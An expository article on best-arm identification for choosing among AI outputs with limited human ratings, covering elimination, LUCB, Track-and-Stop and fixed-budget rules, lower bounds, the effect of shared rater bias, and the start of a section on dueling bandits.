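# Best-arm identification with human raters: choosing between close AI outputs, and what shared rater bias does to the guarantees

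## What does it mean to find the best of several outputs with few ratings?

Best-arm identification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how to find the best of several options when each measurement is noisy and takes time or money. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. A player has a limited number of pulls and wants to find the machine with the highest average payout. With AI systems, the options are often a language model's answers, and a measurement is one person's opinion of one answer.

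A model can write five answers to a prompt in seconds. Finding out which one people like best takes much longer, because people have to read the answers, and readers disagree. A handful of ratings is enough when one answer is far better than the rest, but if two or three are nearly equal, a choice based on so few ratings is almost random, and doing better can take hundreds of ratings per answer. So it makes sense to stop collecting ratings for answers that are clearly not the best and use the remaining ratings on the close ones.

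A team may need to choose a single response that many users will see, a whole model, or a prompt. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), the options are language models that differ in quality and in price per query, and the evidence is comparisons between them. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) considers about 2,200 candidate models, and how hard the problem is depends on the gap between the top two. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) is about choosing which queries to label so that few labels are needed to tell the leading models apart. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists two papers from 2024 in which Chengshuai Shi and colleagues treat the search for a good prompt as best-arm identification.

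Human judgements also go into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting a language model to people's preferences, the model writes candidate outputs, people say which of two they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model a surrogate objective, and whatever it learned from the raters passes into the final system. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls the collection of this data a critical bottleneck. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) say that the common practice of showing raters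 random pairs makes the bottleneck worse, and they found that choosing pairs adaptively did better on small annotation budgets. RLHF is only a partial fit for best-arm identification, because a reward model has to rank many outputs reasonably well, including the mediocre ones, while best-arm identification only has to find the best one.

### Terms and a running example

An *arm* is one of the options, either a candidate output or a model judged over many prompts. A *rating* is one human judgement, either a score for one output or a choice between two. Bandit theorists call it a sample or a pull. The *true quality* of an arm, written θ, is the average rating it would get if raters made no systematic error. An arm's *gap*, written Δ, is the true quality of the best arm minus the true quality of that arm.

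Ratings differ from an arm's true quality, θ, for two reasons. *Noise* is error that averages to zero over many ratings, such as when some raters are strict, others are lenient, and others skim the answer. *Shared bias*, written b, is error on an arm that goes in the same direction across raters. If raters as a group overrate confident prose, collecting more of their ratings does not reduce the bias. The arm's average rating therefore converges to θ + b, its *apparent quality*, which equals its true quality only when b is zero.

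Suppose a model has written five answers, A to E. Each rating is a yes or no to the question "do you approve of this answer?" from someone who has not rated before. Using a new rater each time keeps the ratings independent, so the noise in one carries no information about the noise in the next. The true approval rate, meaning the share of all raters who would approve an answer, is 0.70 for A, 0.66 for B, 0.60 for C, 0.50 for D and 0.40 for E, but nobody running the test knows these numbers.

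| Answer | True approval rate | Gap to A (Δ) | 1/Δ² | Chance of leading A after 100 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.66 | 0.04 | 625 | 27% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 | 7% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.2% |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 11 | under 0.001% |

(The last column rests on the normal approximation and splits ties evenly.)

In the biased version of the example, raters over-approve B by 0.06, so its apparent quality is 0.72 although its true quality is still 0.66. They rate the other four outputs without bias.

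The 1/Δ² column is included because noise shrinks slowly as ratings are added. When an answer has approval rate p, the average of n yes-or-no ratings has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For A, that is 0.046 after 100 ratings, which is more than the gap between A and B. Halving the standard deviation takes 400 ratings, and halving it again takes 1,600. To separate two arms, the noise has to be small compared with their gap, so a gap half as wide needs about four times as many ratings.

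### Finding the best arm versus earning reward

Most bandit research has a different aim, which is to get good results while still learning. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who treats a series of patients with several treatments of unknown efficacy. The doctor wants to heal as many patients as possible, so each use of an inferior treatment counts as a loss. The usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the expected number of successes from always using the best treatment minus the expected number from the rule in use. Among the example outputs, each rating of B would add 0.04 to the regret and each rating of E would add 0.30. A rule with low regret has to use the best arm most of the time while still learning which arm that is.

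Kaufmann and Garivier compare this with a company that tests several versions of its website, then keeps one for a much larger audience. The company accepts some lost sales during the test if the test is short and the final choice is right. This is best-arm identification, also called *pure exploration*. Paying people to rate AI outputs is nearly always a problem of this kind, because a rater's time costs about the same whether the answer on the screen is A or E, and a bad answer harms nobody during the test. The exception is an experiment on live users, where real people receive the bad answers and regret matters again.

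Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that a rule built for low cumulative regret can be slow to find the best arm. They judged a rule by its *simple regret*, the gap of the arm it recommends at the end (0.04 for recommending B, 0.30 for E, 0 for A). Suppose a rule keeps its cumulative regret over n ratings within a constant multiple of some function g(n), whatever the yes-or-no arms in front of it. Then for any set of three or more such arms, with distinct approval rates below 1, there is some order of presenting them in which the expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·g(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. The best achievable g(n) is of order ln n, which makes this lower bound fall only as a power of n. Equal sampling does better in the long run because its simple regret falls exponentially.

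The reason is that a low-regret rule gives any arm that looks inferior only about ln n of its n ratings. If A starts with an unlucky run of noes, the rule moves on to B and returns to A too rarely to correct the mistake quickly. But the theorem describes large n, and Bubeck and colleagues also found that some low-regret rules beat equal sampling when n is small or moderate. With a few hundred ratings, theory alone does not determine whether a low-regret rule or equal sampling is better.

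### Two ways to set the terms

Someone buying ratings can fix either the risk of a wrong choice or the number of ratings. Under *fixed confidence*, the buyer sets an acceptable risk, δ, say 5%, and collects ratings until the evidence meets that standard. The number of ratings is not known in advance, and a good rule keeps its expected value low. Under *fixed budget*, the buyer has a set number of ratings, say 2,000, and a good rule uses them to make the risk as small as possible.

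Under fixed confidence, the number of ratings required grows without limit as the gap between A and B shrinks towards zero. If they were exactly equal, no number of ratings could establish which is better. The usual solution is to set a tolerance ε and accept any arm within ε of the best. With ε = 0.05, either A or B would count as a correct choice, so the task is only to distinguish them from C. Whether a difference of four approvals in a hundred justifies paying for more ratings depends on how the result will be used. Hardly anybody would pay for them to choose a one-off reply, but they may be worth the money when choosing a model or prompt that will serve millions of people.

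### Why equal allocation wastes ratings

Suppose we give every answer the same number of ratings and pick the one with the highest average. To bring the chance that B finishes ahead of A down to 5%, each of the two needs about 735 ratings. Equal allocation therefore takes 3,675 ratings across the five answers, and 1,470 of them go to D and E. The table shows that after 100 ratings each, D has about a 0.2% chance of leading A and E has practically none, so the other 1,270 ratings of D and E do almost nothing to help identify the best answer.

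Suppose instead that A and B get 735 ratings each, C gets 300, and D and E get 100 each. The total is 1,970, a little over half as many as before, and the chance of a wrong choice rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Choosing this split requires knowing in advance which answer is which. An adaptive rule has to learn that from the ratings as they come in, so it needs somewhat more ratings to reach the same accuracy.

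Audibert, Bubeck and Munos gave the general form of this calculation in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. Identifying the best arm takes on the order of the sum of 1/Δ² over the other arms, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. In the example the sum is 761, of which B contributes 625. To compare allocations, they used a version of the sum, H, that also includes the best arm, with its gap set to that of its closest rival. For A to E, H is 1,386. The error of a well-tuned adaptive rule falls like exp(−cn/H), where c is a constant. With K arms, the error of equal allocation falls like exp(−cnΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest gap, so K/Δ² replaces H. This is the value H would have if every arm's gap were as small as B's, and here it is 3,125. That is 2.25 times H, but the constants in the two formulas differ, so the ratio is only a guide to the possible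 saving. Audibert and colleagues note that with only two arms an even split is optimal.

A guarantee that holds for any approval rates requires far more than 3,675 ratings. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, begin with equal allocation as their naive algorithm, which rates each of K arms (4/ε²)·ln(2K/δ) times and returns the one with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, that arm is within ε of the best. For five answers, δ = 0.05 and an ε just under 0.04 (so that B does not count as good enough), the formula gives about 13,250 ratings per answer, or 66,000 altogether. Much of the increase comes from a worst-case inequality that covers any ratings between 0 and 1. But the formula also assigns D and E the full number of ratings, and the rest of the paper is largely about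 avoiding this.

### Where the problem comes from

Statisticians faced this problem in farm and drug trials. Around 1950, the standard analysis of several grain varieties tested whether they all had the same mean yield. A farmer who learns that the varieties differ still does not know which one to plant. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, trace dissatisfaction with this test to Edward Paulson, who asked in 1949 what an experimenter should do after it rejects equality. Paulson suggested kinds of guarantee an experimenter might want, but no practical sampling rule for achieving them.

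In 1954, Robert Bechhofer introduced a procedure that takes a predetermined number of observations from each population. The experimenter computes that number from the desired probability of a correct ranking and the differences between means that the procedure should detect. The smallest such difference became known as the *indifference zone*. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain that something like it is unavoidable because no procedure can identify the larger of two means with the desired reliability when they are close enough. This work grew into the field called ranking and selection. Its early procedures ran in batches because a field trial takes a season. Paulson (1964), in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*, then let the experimenter drop inferior populations during the experiment, an idea that most later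 methods refine.

Computer scientists reached the same question through bandit problems. Even-Dar and colleagues, in work first presented in 2002 and 2003, ignored the reward earned during sampling and counted only the samples needed before choosing an arm. They showed that on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ) samples are enough to find an arm within ε of the best, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved a lower bound in 2004 that matches this up to constants. Fu and Henderson regret that the two fields, which both go back to Bechhofer, have exchanged so few ideas. According to Hong and colleagues, ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed samples with unknown variance, while best-arm identification assumes samples that are bounded or have similarly thin tails. Yes-or-no ratings are bounded, so the bandit results apply to them directly. In those results, the best arm is the one with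 the highest expected sample, which for human ratings means the highest apparent quality.

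## How does an adaptive rule choose what to rate next, and what does it guarantee?

After each rating, an adaptive rule picks which answer to rate next. Under fixed confidence, it also needs a test for when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012) proved in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* that their stopping test keeps the risk of a wrong choice at or below δ, whichever answers the rule picks. With such a test, how the rule spreads its ratings affects only how many it needs. The calculations in this section assume that raters share no bias, so apparent quality and true quality are the same.

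### Successive elimination

Even-Dar and colleagues introduced successive elimination, which rates all the remaining answers equally often and drops each one once it is clearly inferior:

1. Collect one new rating for every remaining answer, so that each of them has n ratings.
2. Compute their averages and the *confidence radius* r(n) = √(ln(4Kn²/δ)/(2n)), where K is the number of answers at the start.
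3. Drop every answer whose average is more than 2r(n) below the highest average.
4. If one answer is left, return it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The radius r(n) is a margin of error, so each answer's interval extends r(n) to either side of its average. The rule drops an answer when its interval no longer overlaps the leader's. With five answers and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.28 after 100 ratings each, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.035 after 10,000.

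E is 0.30 below A. If the averages are close to their expected values, the rule drops E when 2r(n) falls to 0.30, which takes about 400 ratings per answer. It drops D after about 990 ratings per answer and C after about 4,570. It then collects ratings only for A and B until r(n) falls to 0.02, when each has about 33,500. The run takes about 73,000 ratings, of which 67,000 go to A and B. The same test would take 167,500 if it dropped no answers.

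These numbers are much larger than the 735 ratings per answer that bring the chance of misordering A and B down to 5%. But that figure assumes we already know the gap is 0.04 and look at the results only once. Successive elimination doesn't require knowing the gap, and it checks the averages after every round. With that many checks, an ordinary 95% interval would eventually exclude the true average by chance, so the n² inside the logarithm widens the interval to prevent this. At 33,500 ratings, the n² term contributes 20.8 of the logarithm's 26.8.

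The naive algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues needed slightly fewer ratings, 66,000, but only when its tolerance was chosen to fit the true gap. A cautious buyer who set the tolerance at 0.01 would pay for more than a million ratings.

### Why the best answer survives

The proof that successive elimination returns the best answer with probability at least 1 − δ has five steps. Let m be the expected value of one rating of a given answer.

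1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. After n ratings, the chance that the average is r(n) or more away from m is at most 2·exp(−2n·r(n)²). With the radius above, this equals δ/(2Kn²).
2. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, or about 1.64. The chance that a given answer's average is ever that far from m is therefore at most 0.83δ/K, and for all K answers together it is at most 0.83δ. So with probability above 1 − δ, every average stays within r(n) of its m at every n.
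3. **Assumption: m = θ for every answer.** In other words, the average rating converges to true quality.
4. When every average is within r(n) of θ, a rival's average is below its own θ plus r(n), and the best answer's average is above its own θ minus r(n). The rival has the lower θ, so it can lead by less than 2r(n), and the rule never drops the best answer.
5. A rival with gap Δ is behind the best answer by more than Δ − 2r(n). Since r(n) shrinks towards zero, 4r(n) eventually falls to Δ, and by then the rule has dropped the rival.

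Steps 1 and 2 deal with noise and hold whatever the raters are judging. Only the assumption in step 3 connects the ratings to true quality. If raters share a bias, m is θ + b, and the rest of the argument still holds, but for the answer with the highest apparent quality rather than the highest true quality.

In the worst case, B is eliminated when r(n) reaches 0.01, at about 149,000 ratings each, provided that all the averages stay within their radii. The figure of 33,500 is for a typical run, in which the averages are much closer to their expected values than the radius allows.

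Even-Dar and colleagues used a radius about √2 times as wide, and their proof uses the same argument. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of ratings is at most a constant times the sum of ln(K/(δΔ))/Δ² over the inferior answers.

### LUCB: rate the leader and its strongest challenger

Successive elimination gives C 4,570 ratings because it has to rate A and C equally often until their intervals separate. If A already had a very narrow interval, a much wider one would be enough to rule out C. LUCB, the algorithm of Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues, takes advantage of this. Its name stands for lower and upper confidence bounds, which are the two ends of an answer's interval. After one rating of every answer, each round goes as follows:

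1. Find the leader, the answer with the highest average.
2. Among the others, find the challenger, the answer with the highest upper bound.
3. If the challenger's upper bound is below the leader's lower bound, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise, rate the leader and the challenger once each.

An answer with few ratings can be the challenger even when its average is mediocre, because its wide interval may give it the highest upper bound. Rating it narrows the interval, and then another answer usually becomes the challenger.

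The analysis depends on the midpoint between the two best answers, which is 0.68 for A and B. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved that at least one of the two answers rated in each round has an interval that still contains the midpoint, unless some answer's interval lies entirely on the wrong side of it. LUCB can therefore stop once A's interval is entirely above 0.68 and all the others are entirely below. This requires a radius of 0.02 for A and B, 0.08 for C, 0.18 for D and 0.28 for E. With the radius formula used for successive elimination, C needs about 1,620 ratings, D 265 and E 97. A and B still need 33,500 each, so the total is 69,000 instead of 73,000. The saving is small because most of the ratings were already going to A and B.

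Another advantage of LUCB is that it never drops an answer for good. If successive elimination mistakenly drops A, it has to keep comparing B with C, and such runs can be very long, as Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out. Under LUCB, an answer with an unlucky start can become the challenger again. This let them bound the expected number of ratings over all runs, including those that end in a mistake. The bound is of order H·ln(H/δ), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over all arms, including the best.

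In the example, H is 1,386, and A and B account for about 90% of it. The bound as stated, with its constant of 292, comes to more than four million ratings. It describes how the number of ratings needed grows as gaps shrink, but it is useless for planning a budget.

In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak simulated successive elimination and LUCB on six arms with evenly spaced means. Successive elimination dropped arms one at a time, and for a long while its sampling did little to indicate which arm was best. LUCB soon concentrated its samples on the top arms. The simulations also included UCB, a rule designed to maximize reward, which always samples the arm with the highest upper bound. It tends to sample the best arm far more often than the second best, although telling two close arms apart takes about the same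 number of samples from each.

An algorithm can have the best theoretical growth rate and still need many ratings in practice. In *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) gave a fixed-confidence algorithm called exponential-gap elimination. The number of ratings it needs grows like the sum of ln(ln(1/Δ²))/Δ², and no rule can improve on this growth for two arms as the gap shrinks. But in Jamieson and Nowak's simulations, it hardly did better than sampling every arm equally with a good stopping test. They attribute this to a subroutine called median elimination, which discards the worse half of the arms in each round. Run by itself on A to E with a tolerance just under 0.04, median elimination would need about 190,000 ratings of each answer in its first round.

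### How few ratings could any rule need?

In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) proved a lower bound that applies to every rule with a fixed-confidence guarantee. The proof compares the real situation, in which A is best, with an imaginary one in which a different answer is best. A rule with δ = 0.05 must return A at least 95% of the time in the real situation and at most 5% of the time in the imaginary one. It can only do this if the ratings differ enough between the two situations for the rule to tell them apart.

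The Kullback–Leibler divergence d(x, y) measures how much evidence one rating supplies, on average, for a true mean of x against an imaginary mean of y. For Gaussian (normally distributed) ratings with variance σ², it is (x − y)²/(2σ²). For yes-or-no ratings it is x·ln(x/y) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)), also written kl(x, y). Let μ be the list of true means and λ the list of imaginary ones. Then for every λ with a different best arm, the expected numbers of ratings N must satisfy

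Σ E[Nₐ]·d(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total evidence required, which is 2.65 at δ = 0.05.

Suppose there are two answers, A and B, with Gaussian ratings of variance 1/4, the largest variance possible for a yes-or-no rating. The imaginary situation that is hardest to rule out has both means at about 0.68, with B slightly ahead. Each mean then differs from its true value by only 0.02, so each rating adds 0.02²/(2 × 1/4) = 0.0008 units of evidence. Reaching 2.65 takes about 3,300 ratings, or 1,650 per answer. In general, comparing two answers with Gaussian ratings requires at least (8σ²/Δ²)·kl(δ, 1 − δ) ratings.

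In the formula, evidence per rating depends on the square of the distance that the means have to move, so halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed. If B's approval rate were 0.68, each mean would move by 0.01, one rating would supply 0.0002 units of evidence, and the minimum would be about 13,250 ratings. For successive elimination, the number of ratings per answer rises slightly more than fourfold, from 33,500 to about 149,000, because the logarithm in its radius also grows.

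The minimum of 3,300 ratings is more than the 1,470 (735 for each of A and B) that achieve 5% error when the gap is known, because the lower bound covers rules that are right at least 95% of the time for any gap. A fixed sample of 735 each would have a much higher error rate if the gap were 0.01.

With more than two arms, the minimum depends on how the rule divides its ratings. Garivier and Kaufmann write the bound as

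E[τ] ≥ T*(μ)·kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ·d(μₐ, λₐ).

Here τ is the total number of ratings and w is the share that goes to each arm. The minimum over λ finds the hypothetical case that those shares are worst at ruling out, and the maximum finds the shares that make this worst case easiest to rule out. For Gaussian arms, T* lies between 2σ²·H and 4σ²·H, so H measures a problem's difficulty to within a factor of two.

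For A to E with σ² = 1/4, T* is about 1,320 and the minimum is about 3,500 ratings. The best split gives A and B 47% of the ratings each, C 4%, D 1% and E 0.4%. Adding C, D and E to A and B raises the minimum by only about 200 ratings.

### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the approval rates, which nobody knows. Garivier and Kaufmann built Track-and-Stop to estimate the shares during the run and follow them. After t ratings in total:

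1. Compute the shares that would be best if the current averages were the true approval rates.
2. If any answer has fewer than √t − K/2 ratings, rate the one with the fewest.
3. Otherwise, rate the answer that is furthest behind its share.
4. For the leader a and each rival b, compute Z = Nₐ·d(x̄ₐ, x̄ₐᵦ) + Nᵦ·d(x̄ᵦ, x̄ₐᵦ), where x̄ₐ and x̄ᵦ are their averages and x̄ₐᵦ is the average of all their ratings pooled. Stop when the smallest Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ).

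Z measures the evidence against the possibility that the rival is at least as good as the leader. The second step guards against an unlucky start, after which the estimated shares might give the best answer almost no ratings, too few to correct the mistake. Garivier and Kaufmann found that this step is rarely used, but without it a run might never end when the second- and third-best answers are tied.

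On A to E, Track-and-Stop would typically need about 17,000 ratings, while successive elimination would need 73,000. Most of this improvement comes from the stopping test. Successive elimination puts a separate margin of error around each answer, whereas Track-and-Stop uses Z to test the difference between two answers directly, with a smaller logarithm in the threshold. If successive elimination used Z to decide which answers to drop, it would need only about 17,800 ratings.

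| Answer | Successive elimination | LUCB | Track-and-Stop | Lower bound (σ² = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33,500 | 33,500 | 8,100 | 1,660 |
| B | 33,500 | 33,500 | 8,000 | 1,650 |
| C | 4,570 | 1,620 | 700 | 140 |
| D | 990 | 265 | 170 | 34 |
| E | 400 | 97 | 130 | 15 |
| Total | 73,000 | 69,000 | 17,100 | 3,500 |

(Typical ratings needed at δ = 0.05, with all averages at their expected values. The first two rules use the same radius.)

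Garivier and Kaufmann measured the same effect in simulations with yes-or-no arms and δ = 0.1, averaging over 3,000 runs. They used intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which are tighter than Hoeffding's, for LUCB and one version of elimination.

| Approval rates | Track-and-Stop | Elimination with the Z test | LUCB | Elimination with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.43, 0.40 | 4,052 | 4,516 | 8,437 | 9,590 |
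| 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 1,406 | 3,078 | 2,716 | 3,334 |

Elimination with the Z test is nearly as fast as Track-and-Stop in the first problem but takes more than twice as long in the second. An elimination rule has to rate the last two remaining arms equally often, which wastes ratings when the best shares are unequal. In the second problem, four arms are nearly tied behind the leader, and the best shares give the leader 34% of the ratings and the runner-up 25%. In the first problem, with arms A to E, the top two shares are nearly the same, so elimination wastes few ratings.

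Track-and-Stop is optimal as δ goes to zero, meaning that its expected number of ratings divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*. At δ = 0.05 it is still far from the minimum. On A to E, it requires evidence of 14.8 before stopping, compared with 2.65 in the lower bound, because its threshold includes the logarithm of the number of ratings. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggested that a much lower threshold would still keep the risk below δ, but they did not have a proof.

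Kaufmann and Garivier describe a second line of research that holds δ fixed and lets the gap shrink instead, which leads to a different notion of optimality. They would like a single algorithm that is optimal in both senses and has a bound for finite δ. *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) gives a finite-δ bound for Gaussian arms, using a variant of Track-and-Stop called Exploration-Biased Sampling. Finite-δ bounds are the ones that matter for human ratings, because few people choosing between AI answers need an error risk as low as one in a billion.

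### Accepting an answer that is close enough

All of these rules use most of their ratings to distinguish A from B. Setting a tolerance ε avoids most of those ratings when a difference of 0.04 doesn't matter to the buyer.

In LUCB, the tolerance changes only the stopping condition. The rule now stops when the challenger's upper bound is less than ε above the leader's lower bound. With ε = 0.05, it can stop when the radius for A and B reaches 0.045 instead of 0.02, which takes about 5,750 ratings each instead of 33,500. The total falls from 69,000 to about 12,700. If A and B were exactly tied, LUCB would still stop after about 20,700 ratings of each. Even-Dar and colleagues modify successive elimination in a similar way. Their version stops once all the survivors have enough ratings for the tolerance and returns the one with the highest average.

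The returned answer is then within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, but this guarantee doesn't establish which of the acceptable answers is better. A tolerance of ε = 0.10 would make C acceptable too.

Bechhofer's indifference-zone guarantee is similar to the ε guarantee in bandit theory, but weaker. Its procedures select the best arm with the desired probability when that arm's lead exceeds the smallest difference worth detecting. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee a near-best choice when the lead is smaller, and they cite counterexamples. With an indifference zone of 0.05, A's lead over B is too small for the guarantee to apply, so it doesn't limit the chance of picking any of the answers, including C. A buyer who wants protection in this case needs a procedure that guarantees *good selection*, which is the same thing as the ε guarantee.

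A buyer might also want to see all the good answers and choose among them by price or length. In *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue that this may be the most natural objective in many applications. But it can be much harder than finding one good answer. With ε = 0.05, the cut-off in the example is 0.65 and B is at 0.66, so the rule has to establish that B is above the cut-off when the margin is only 0.01. A rule that returns one good answer doesn't need to determine whether B is above the cut-off.

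Another way to handle ties is to allow more than one best arm. The lower bound of Garivier and Kaufmann assumes a single best arm. Degenne and Koolen extended the theory to an unknown number of tied best arms, with an algorithm called sticky Track-and-Stop. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) covers the case where that number is known and gives a new lower bound and a version of Track-and-Stop that achieves it. These methods help with exact ties, but two AI answers are more likely to be nearly tied, and for near-ties a tolerance is still the practical solution.

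### Spending a fixed number of ratings

With a fixed budget there is no stopping test, so the only problem is how to divide the ratings. Karnin and colleagues introduced sequential halving, which splits the budget T equally across log₂K rounds, rounded up to a whole number. Each round gives every remaining answer the same number of ratings, then keeps the better-rated half, rounding up when the number of answers is odd.

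With five answers and 1,500 ratings, there are three rounds of 500:

| Round | Answers left | Ratings each | What happens in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100 | D and E drop out |
| 2 | A, B, C | 166 | C drops out |
| 3 | A, B | 250 | the higher average wins |

A and B each receive 516 ratings, compared with 300 under equal allocation. If the final decision pools the ratings from all three rounds, the chance of putting B ahead of A is about 8%, compared with 15% under equal allocation. The risk of dropping A in an earlier round adds less than one percentage point to the chance of error. If the final decision used only the 250 ratings each output received in the last round, it would misorder A and B about 17% of the time, which is worse than equal allocation.

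The older *successive rejects* algorithm of Audibert and colleagues drops one answer at a time over K − 1 phases. On the same budget, it gives A and B 420 ratings each, C 280, D 210 and E 168, and misorders A and B about 11% of the time. It gives D and E more ratings than sequential halving does, which is wasteful in this example but would help if three or four answers were close.

Sequential halving needs about 2,130 ratings in total to reduce the chance of misordering A and B to 5%, compared with 3,675 for equal allocation. That is far below Track-and-Stop's 17,000, but a fixed-budget rule like sequential halving doesn't report how reliable its answer is. If B's true approval rate were 0.69, the same 1,500 ratings would misorder A and B about 36% of the time without warning the buyer, whereas a fixed-confidence rule would keep collecting ratings.

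The error bounds use H and a related quantity, H₂. With the arms ranked from best to worst, H₂ is the largest value of an arm's rank divided by its squared gap. For A to E, B gives the largest value, 2 × 625 = 1,250. H₂ is never larger than H, and H is at most ln(2K) times H₂.

| Rule | What it has to know | Upper bound on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-E | T, K and H | 2TK·exp(−(T − K)/(18H)) |
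| Successive rejects | T and K | (K(K − 1)/2)·exp(−(T − K)/(L·H₂)), with L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K |
| Sequential halving | T and K | a constant times log₂K·exp(−T/(8H₂·log₂K)) |

The first two bounds are from Audibert and colleagues. The third is Karnin and colleagues' result, as stated in *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021). UCB-E always rates the answer with the highest upper bound, using intervals wide enough to ensure a lot of exploration. The right width depends on H, which the buyer doesn't know. Audibert and colleagues considered estimating H during the run but did not believe this would generally preserve the guarantee. An overestimate of H makes the intervals too narrow, so a good answer with a bad start may never get another rating.

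None of these bounds is informative for 1,500 ratings of A to E. The bound for successive rejects is about 5, and a probability can't exceed 1. It falls to 5% only at about 11,800 ratings, although in practice roughly 2,600 are enough to reduce the chance of misordering A and B to 5%. The bounds are more useful for comparing how rules behave as budgets and numbers of answers grow.

For growing budgets, the main open question was whether the logarithm of K in the exponent was necessary. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no rule can achieve an error of about exp(−T/H) on every problem without knowing H. They showed that, for large enough budgets and numbers of arms, every rule has a chance of error of at least (1/6)·exp(−400T/(ln(K)·H)) on some problem, where their H leaves out the best arm. Many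 researchers had expected a rule to achieve exp(−T/H), since the corresponding result holds under fixed confidence.

A fixed-confidence rule can collect more ratings if a problem turns out to be hard, while a fixed-budget rule has a set number of ratings, chosen before the difficulty is known. The extra factor of ln(K) comes from not knowing the difficulty in advance. It is unavoidable on problems where many outputs are close to the best, so a team comparing hundreds of similar outputs should expect to need the extra ratings. With five outputs, ln(K) is only 1.6. The formula's constant of 400 is far too large for it to predict an actual error rate.

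Carpentier and Locatelli's result shows that successive rejects has the optimal worst-case rate, but it doesn't give the best possible error on each problem. Under fixed confidence, T* determines the fewest ratings needed on average for each problem when δ is small. *Open Problem* (2023) poses the problem of finding a fixed-budget equivalent.

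## What changes when raters compare two outputs instead of scoring one?

The rules described so far assume that a rater judges one answer at a time. But raters often see two AI answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, as in RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by people's votes.

*Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence from search evaluation that people compare two results faster and more accurately than they grade single ones, and notice small differences they would otherwise miss. A score also depends on how strict the rater is, so a yes from a lenient rater means less than a yes from a strict one. A choice between two answers doesn't depend on this, although raters may still share a bias towards one of the answers.

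In the *dueling bandit* problem, every rating is a comparison, or duel, between two arms i and j. Arm i wins with an unknown probability pᵢⱼ, and arm j wins with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. K arms give K(K − 1)/2 such unknown probabilities, which is 10 for five arms and 4,950 for a hundred.

### What "best" means when there are only win rates

Pairwise win rates don't always identify a single best arm, so there are several definitions of "best". The *Condorcet winner* beats every other arm more than half the time. The *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other arms. The *Borda winner* has the highest win rate averaged over the other arms.

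| Output | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Opponents beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 55% | 55% | 2 | 55% |
| Q | 45% | – | 90% | 1 | 67.5% |
| R | 45% | 10% | – | 0 | 27.5% |

P is the Condorcet winner and therefore also the Copeland winner, but Q is the Borda winner. If R instead beat P 55% of the time, the preferences would form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. No output would be the Condorcet winner, all three would tie for Copeland winner, and Q would still be the Borda winner.

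In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) argue for the Borda winner. They imagine one T-shirt design that beats every rival by 51% to 49% (the Condorcet winner) and another that loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest (the Borda winner). They would choose the second. They add that small errors in the estimated win rates can easily change the Condorcet winner, because an error can move a win rate near one half to the other side.

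A drawback of the Borda winner is that it depends on which other outputs are in the pool. If R is removed from the table, P becomes the Borda winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about P and Q. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, deserves to be selected because people prefer it to every alternative. In that paper's data on search-ranking methods, the Copeland and Borda winners coincided in only 51% of the sampled sets of win rates.

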